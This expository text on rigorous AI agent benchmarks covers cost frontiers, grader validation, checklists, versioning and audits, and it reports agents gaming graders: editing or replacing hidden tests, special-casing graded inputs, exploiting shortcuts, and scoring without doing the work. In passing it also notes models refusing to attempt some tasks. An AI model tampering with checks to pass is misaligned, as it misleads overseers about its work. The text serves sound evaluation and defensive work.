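| Cap per task | A solves | A's average cost | B solves | B's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 40% | $0.38 | 0% | $0.50 |
| $1 | 60% | $0.64 | 30% | $0.94 |
| $2 | 60% | $0.64 | 70% | $1.48 |
| $4 | 60% | $0.64 | 80% | $1.98 |

Agent A solves twice as many tasks as agent B with a cap of $1, but B solves more with a cap of $2. A leaderboard with only one cap would show just one of these results.

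An option is on the cost-accuracy frontier if no other option beats it on cost or accuracy while at least matching it on the other. The frontier includes A with either of the two lower caps and B with either of the two higher caps. B with a $1 cap is not on it, because A costs less and solves more.

Kapoor and colleagues use a stricter version that also allows mixtures of agents. Suppose a company randomly sends 63% of its tasks to B with the $4 cap and the rest to A with the $1 cap. It would pay about $1.48 per task on average and solve about 72.5% of the tasks. B with a $2 cap costs the same on average but solves only 70%, so it is not on this frontier. It could still be the best choice for someone who must never spend more than $2 on a task, because tasks in the mixture sometimes cost $4.

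On average, fewer than a third of the models Kapoor and colleagues tested were on each benchmark's frontier. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive, was on the frontier for only one benchmark, while the very cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven of nine. An agent on the frontier may still not be good enough to use, because the cheapest option can qualify with a low score. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved only 24% of the 50 coding tasks, for less than $5 in total.

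The frontier also leaves out what a failure costs the user. In the invented example, B with the $4 cap costs $134 more than A over 100 tasks and solves 20 more, or $6.70 for each additional solution. If a programmer spends $10 worth of time identifying and discarding each failed patch, A's 40 failures add $400 and B's 20 add $200. This brings the total to $464 for A and $398 for B, so B is cheaper overall despite its higher model bill.

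## How should such an evaluation be validated, maintained and reported?

Designers can test a grader, like any other program, by running it on work whose quality they already know. This would have caught some of the faults that audits found after release. For example, if someone had run a second correct solution to pylint-4551 through the hidden tests, it would have failed because the tests require a function name that isn't in the task description.

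### Solutions with a known verdict

In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the benchmark of 100 tasks written by engineers, the software that builds a task's container also grades three versions of the code: the reference solution, the untouched repository, and the repository with only a comment added. The build fails unless the reference solution scores exactly 1 and meets every criterion, and the other two versions score 0 and miss every criterion. A check that old features still work would pass on the untouched repository, so engineers have to make it a gate, which carries no points, or combine it with a check of the new behaviour.

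These tests cover one correct solution and two that do nothing, but most real attempts fall in between. Vrdoljak and colleagues therefore added control patches to nearly half of the tasks. The grader must pass a correct alternative solution on 35 tasks, give a lazy or empty patch a low score on 42, and fail an adversarial patch on 30. An adversarial patch might edit the tests, special-case the graded inputs or disable the feature under test.

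The same controls work for a web task:

| Control | Export bug | Kettle order | Required verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Correct the comparison in the loop | A script orders the right kettle | Pass | A broken environment or grader |
| Untouched | Leave the code alone | Stop immediately | Fail | Credit for no work |
| Inert | Add a comment | Look at kettles, then claim to have ordered one | Fail | Credit for activity or claims |
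| Alternative | Use a library call instead of the loop | Order a different kettle that is equally cheap and large enough | Pass | A check that is too strict |
| Lazy | Add an empty row to the file | Put the kettle in the basket but don't order it | Fail | A check that misses a requirement |
| Adversarial | Special-case exactly 100 rows | Order every kettle in the shop | Fail | A check that an agent can exploit |

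On a copied site, the evaluator resets the database before each control run. Evaluators can't continually place test orders on a live shop, but a script can at least check regularly that the product in the task, such as a kettle, is still for sale. When a task is deliberately impossible, the correct response leaves the database in the same state as doing nothing, so the grader also has to require the agent to say why the task can't be done, as in WebArena Verified.

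A grader can pass these controls and still be unreliable, since it may accept one alternative solution and reject the next. Vrdoljak and colleagues have not yet measured how often their graders misjudge real attempts, but they plan to have an independent judge review a sample.

Even a longer series of checks can miss broken tasks. Before accepting a task for Terminal-Bench, reviewers run the reference solution and an agent that does nothing, read the trajectories of leading agents, and tell some agents to cheat if they can. Justin Bauer, one of the reviewers, then studied whether the hardest tasks were solvable. He reports in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) that a few were not, although all had passed the earlier checks. Some had instructions that did not match what the grader checked, and others had a time limit too short for the work. A reference solution can pass in both cases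 because its author knew what the grader checked and had already worked out the solution. Bauer also ran reference solutions in parallel and back to back, which exposed failures that a single clean run does not reveal.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned such precautions into a checklist based on two conditions in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. A benchmark has *task validity* if an agent can solve a task exactly when it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It has *outcome validity* if the grader reports success exactly when the agent has solved the task. A task that requires an out-of-stock kettle violates task validity, and a grading script that accepts the wrong kettle violates outcome validity.

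The checklist has three parts:

- **Task validity:** Designers should specify tool versions, handle outages and rate limits, clear old data between tasks, keep the solutions out of the agent's reach, and freeze the environment. They should also verify the reference answers, provide an automatic solver, and investigate odd results, such as an agent that fails only the easy tasks.
- **Outcome validity:** The items depend on the grader. Text matching should accept equivalent wording and reject a reply that lists every possible answer. Designers should check tests by hand and measure how much of the code they reach. A check of a database should cover records that ought to stay the same, and a model judge needs evidence of its accuracy and consistency.
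- **Reporting:** Designers should publish the harness, estimate the effect of known flaws, give confidence intervals, and include results for people and for trivial agents.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Some of the flaws let agents score points without attempting the tasks. In the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service suite, 38% of the tasks are intentionally impossible, and the grader checks only that the database has not changed. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, while one based on GPT-4o scored 35%. On WebArena, an agent that did nothing passed 4.4% of the tasks because the model judge accepted an empty reply where the expected answer was "N/A". In SWE-Lancer, a suite of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score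 100% by replacing the hidden tests inside a password-protected archive, which it could do without the password.

Some flaws lowered scores instead. OSWorld's browser tasks relied on live pages, and changes to those pages had broken 13 of 46 tasks. The checklist therefore advises against using websites that keep changing, though suites on the live web cannot follow that advice.

A checklist can record that a safeguard exists without testing whether it works. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified full marks for task validity, partly because every task came with a merged human fix. Such a fix proves that the bug could be repaired, but the issue may still lack information needed to pass the tests, and OpenAI's audit later found many tasks where it did. Completing the checklist still helps expose omissions. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to a new benchmark and identifies the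 lack of a human baseline as the main gap.

### Repairing a benchmark that people already use

Terminal-Bench's maintainers now treat the benchmark as software that needs regular updates. Version 2.1, from May 2026, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page attributes the problems to changes in outside software, resource limits that were too tight for valid solutions, and instructions that did not match the tests. Version 3.0 followed in July with 74 new tasks, and version 4.0 in August.

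For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team used the method from Anthropic's resource experiment to recalibrate the limits on time, memory and processing power so that they would not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its maximum reply length, and the team had not switched on a setting that allows longer replies.

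The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, with every current model family solving them five times out of five. Models refused to attempt another two, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

The version number has three parts, which tell evaluators what to do with old results:

| Part that changes | Typical change | Old results |
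|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | New tasks, clearer instructions, more memory | Rerun the agents |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | A test that was too strict, a loophole in the grader | Regrade the saved work |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation | Keep |

Regrading is possible because the agent and the grader have used separate containers since version 3.0. After each attempt, the harness saves the files the agent produced and passes them to the grader. But a new check can use only what the harness saved. If a web harness saved the order but not the payment record, nobody could later check which card the agent used. Regrading can also underrate an agent that used a loophole but could have solved the task without it.

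Reruns avoid both problems but are expensive. Sonnet 5's leaderboard run used 21.6 billion tokens, and Snorkel AI puts its cost at $9,600. Some developers will not pay for a rerun after every update, so their older agents may disappear from the current leaderboard.

Repairs also make it harder to follow progress over time. Suppose an agent solves 25 of 74 tasks, or 33.8%. If the maintainers drop two tasks that every agent solves, its score falls to 31.9%, even though the agent has not changed. If they keep replacing easy tasks with hard ones, scores can stay flat for years while agents improve. Repairs may also correct more unfair failures than mistaken passes, because developers have more reason to report a task that their agent fails unfairly than one it passes by mistake.

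Leaving a benchmark unchanged does not guarantee comparable scores either. One task in the first version of Terminal-Bench involved downloading a video from YouTube, but the site's defences against bots kept changing, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next (Terminal-Bench, 2025, announcing version 2.0). Errors in an unchanged benchmark can also favour some agents over others. It is therefore better to repair the benchmark and number each version clearly, provided that the old version stays available and the maintainers test some agents on both. The Terminal-Bench team did this for version 3.0 with six models. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, so the lower score does not indicate a decline in the model.

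### Public audits and private tasks

Leaderboard users rarely learn any of this from the score. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard include an audit trail. The trail would describe how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the designers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard would also show a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks, such as the "Expert-SWE" suite on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without describing its composition or vetting.

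Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing the results of its two SWE-bench audits without labels for individual tasks. With labels, anyone could compare its findings on SWE-bench Pro with those of other auditors and recalculate old scores on the sound tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's two reviews flagged about 23% and 25%, close to the top of that range, if one leaves out tasks whose main fault is lax tests, which do not make a task unsolvable. Similar totals do not mean that the auditors flagged the same tasks. If two audits each flagged 24% of the tasks at random, only about 6% of the benchmark would be on both lists.

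*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, contains a good example of an audit trail. Reviewers examined all 2,912 attempts on the leaderboard and set eight scores to zero because the agents had exploited a shortcut or broken a rule. The paper lists the models involved and how much each one's average changed. The largest change was 0.13 points, and no ranks changed.

An audit trail should also show whether a leak was ruled out or just not found. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, examined three routes by which answers could reach an agent in each of nine benchmark set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard: training, lookups during the attempt, and the evaluation software itself. They called a route closed only if they had complete evidence, and none of the 27 routes met that standard. They confirmed leaks in only four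 set-ups, including AssistantBench, and all of these leaks came through the evaluation software.

The argument for secrecy is that published tasks and solutions end up in training data. After its first audit, OpenAI called for more privately written benchmarks. ExpertCrowd-SWE keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. Labels can also leak information. A note that a test expects a function called `get_annotation` reveals the missing detail, and a developer can use a list of lax tests to see where wrong patches will pass.

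Some tasks could never be public. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on code licensed from companies, which is closer to many buyers' work than open-source projects are. But it has only ten tasks, so a score near 40% could have a standard error of up to 15 points from the choice of tasks alone, however many attempts each agent makes.

Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold labels for SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, because their tests and fixes are already public. For private tasks, a benchmark's owner could let outside auditors inspect everything and publish the number of errors they find. The owner could also publish each agent's result on every task under an arbitrary task number, so that readers could compare agents precisely without seeing the tasks.

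### A complete result statement

A published score should come with enough detail for readers to judge it. Here is a statement for an invented agent on an invented coding benchmark:

| Item | Entry | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | RepairSet 2.1.0, 204 tasks | Comparing scores from different versions |
| Model and scaffold | Larch 3, high reasoning setting, in Tern 1.8 | Crediting the model with the scaffold's work |
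| Budget | 300 steps and $5 per attempt; work graded as it stands at the limit | Mistaking a larger budget for greater ability |
| Hardware | 4 processor cores, 8 GB of memory guaranteed, 16 GB at most | Mistaking crashes for the agent's failures |
| Runs | 5, all counted | Reporting only the luckiest run |
| Score and interval | pass@1 of 62.0%; 95% interval over tasks from 55.8% to 68.2% | Treating a chance difference as a real lead |
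| Cost | $1,860 in total, or $3.00 per pass | Hiding an expensive gain |
| Excluded tasks | 4, listed by name, whose reference solution failed on this hardware; 60.8% if counted as failures | Dropping tasks because the agent failed them |
| Grader's measured error | Of 100 passes checked, 6 were wrong; of 100 failures checked, 15 were correct | Taking the grader's verdicts as the truth |

Evaluators should state whether an interval reflects the choice of tasks or only repeated runs. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the intervals that reflect the choice of tasks are 3.3 to 5.5 points either way, while those that reflect only repeated runs are 0.4 to 1.9 points. Evaluators should report excluded attempts as well as excluded tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and reran attempts that reached the step or reply limit, including 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash, so that model's score leaves out some of its failures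 to finish.

The last row of the table allows a correction. If 6% of the passes are wrong and 15% of the failures are correct, the estimated true success rate is

0.62 × 0.94 + 0.38 × 0.15 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

Checking only 200 verdicts adds about four points of uncertainty either way. Reviewers can support their findings with a test that checks a requirement of the task, passes on the gold patch and fails on the agent's patch. *TestJack* (2026) calls such a test a witness. Anyone can rerun it, although people may still disagree about whether the task implied that requirement.

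A single overall error rate is not enough to correct a score. Zhu and colleagues give an example report for BIRD, a database-query benchmark in which 11.65% of sampled reference answers were wrong. Their formula assumes that 11.65% of passes and 11.65% of failures are wrong, which would lower a score of 60% to 57.7%. But a wrong reference answer is more likely to fail a correct query than to pass an incorrect one, so the true score is probably above 60%.

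For a web agent, the statement should also specify whether the sites were live or copied, when and from where the agent visited them, and what happened when it encountered a CAPTCHA.
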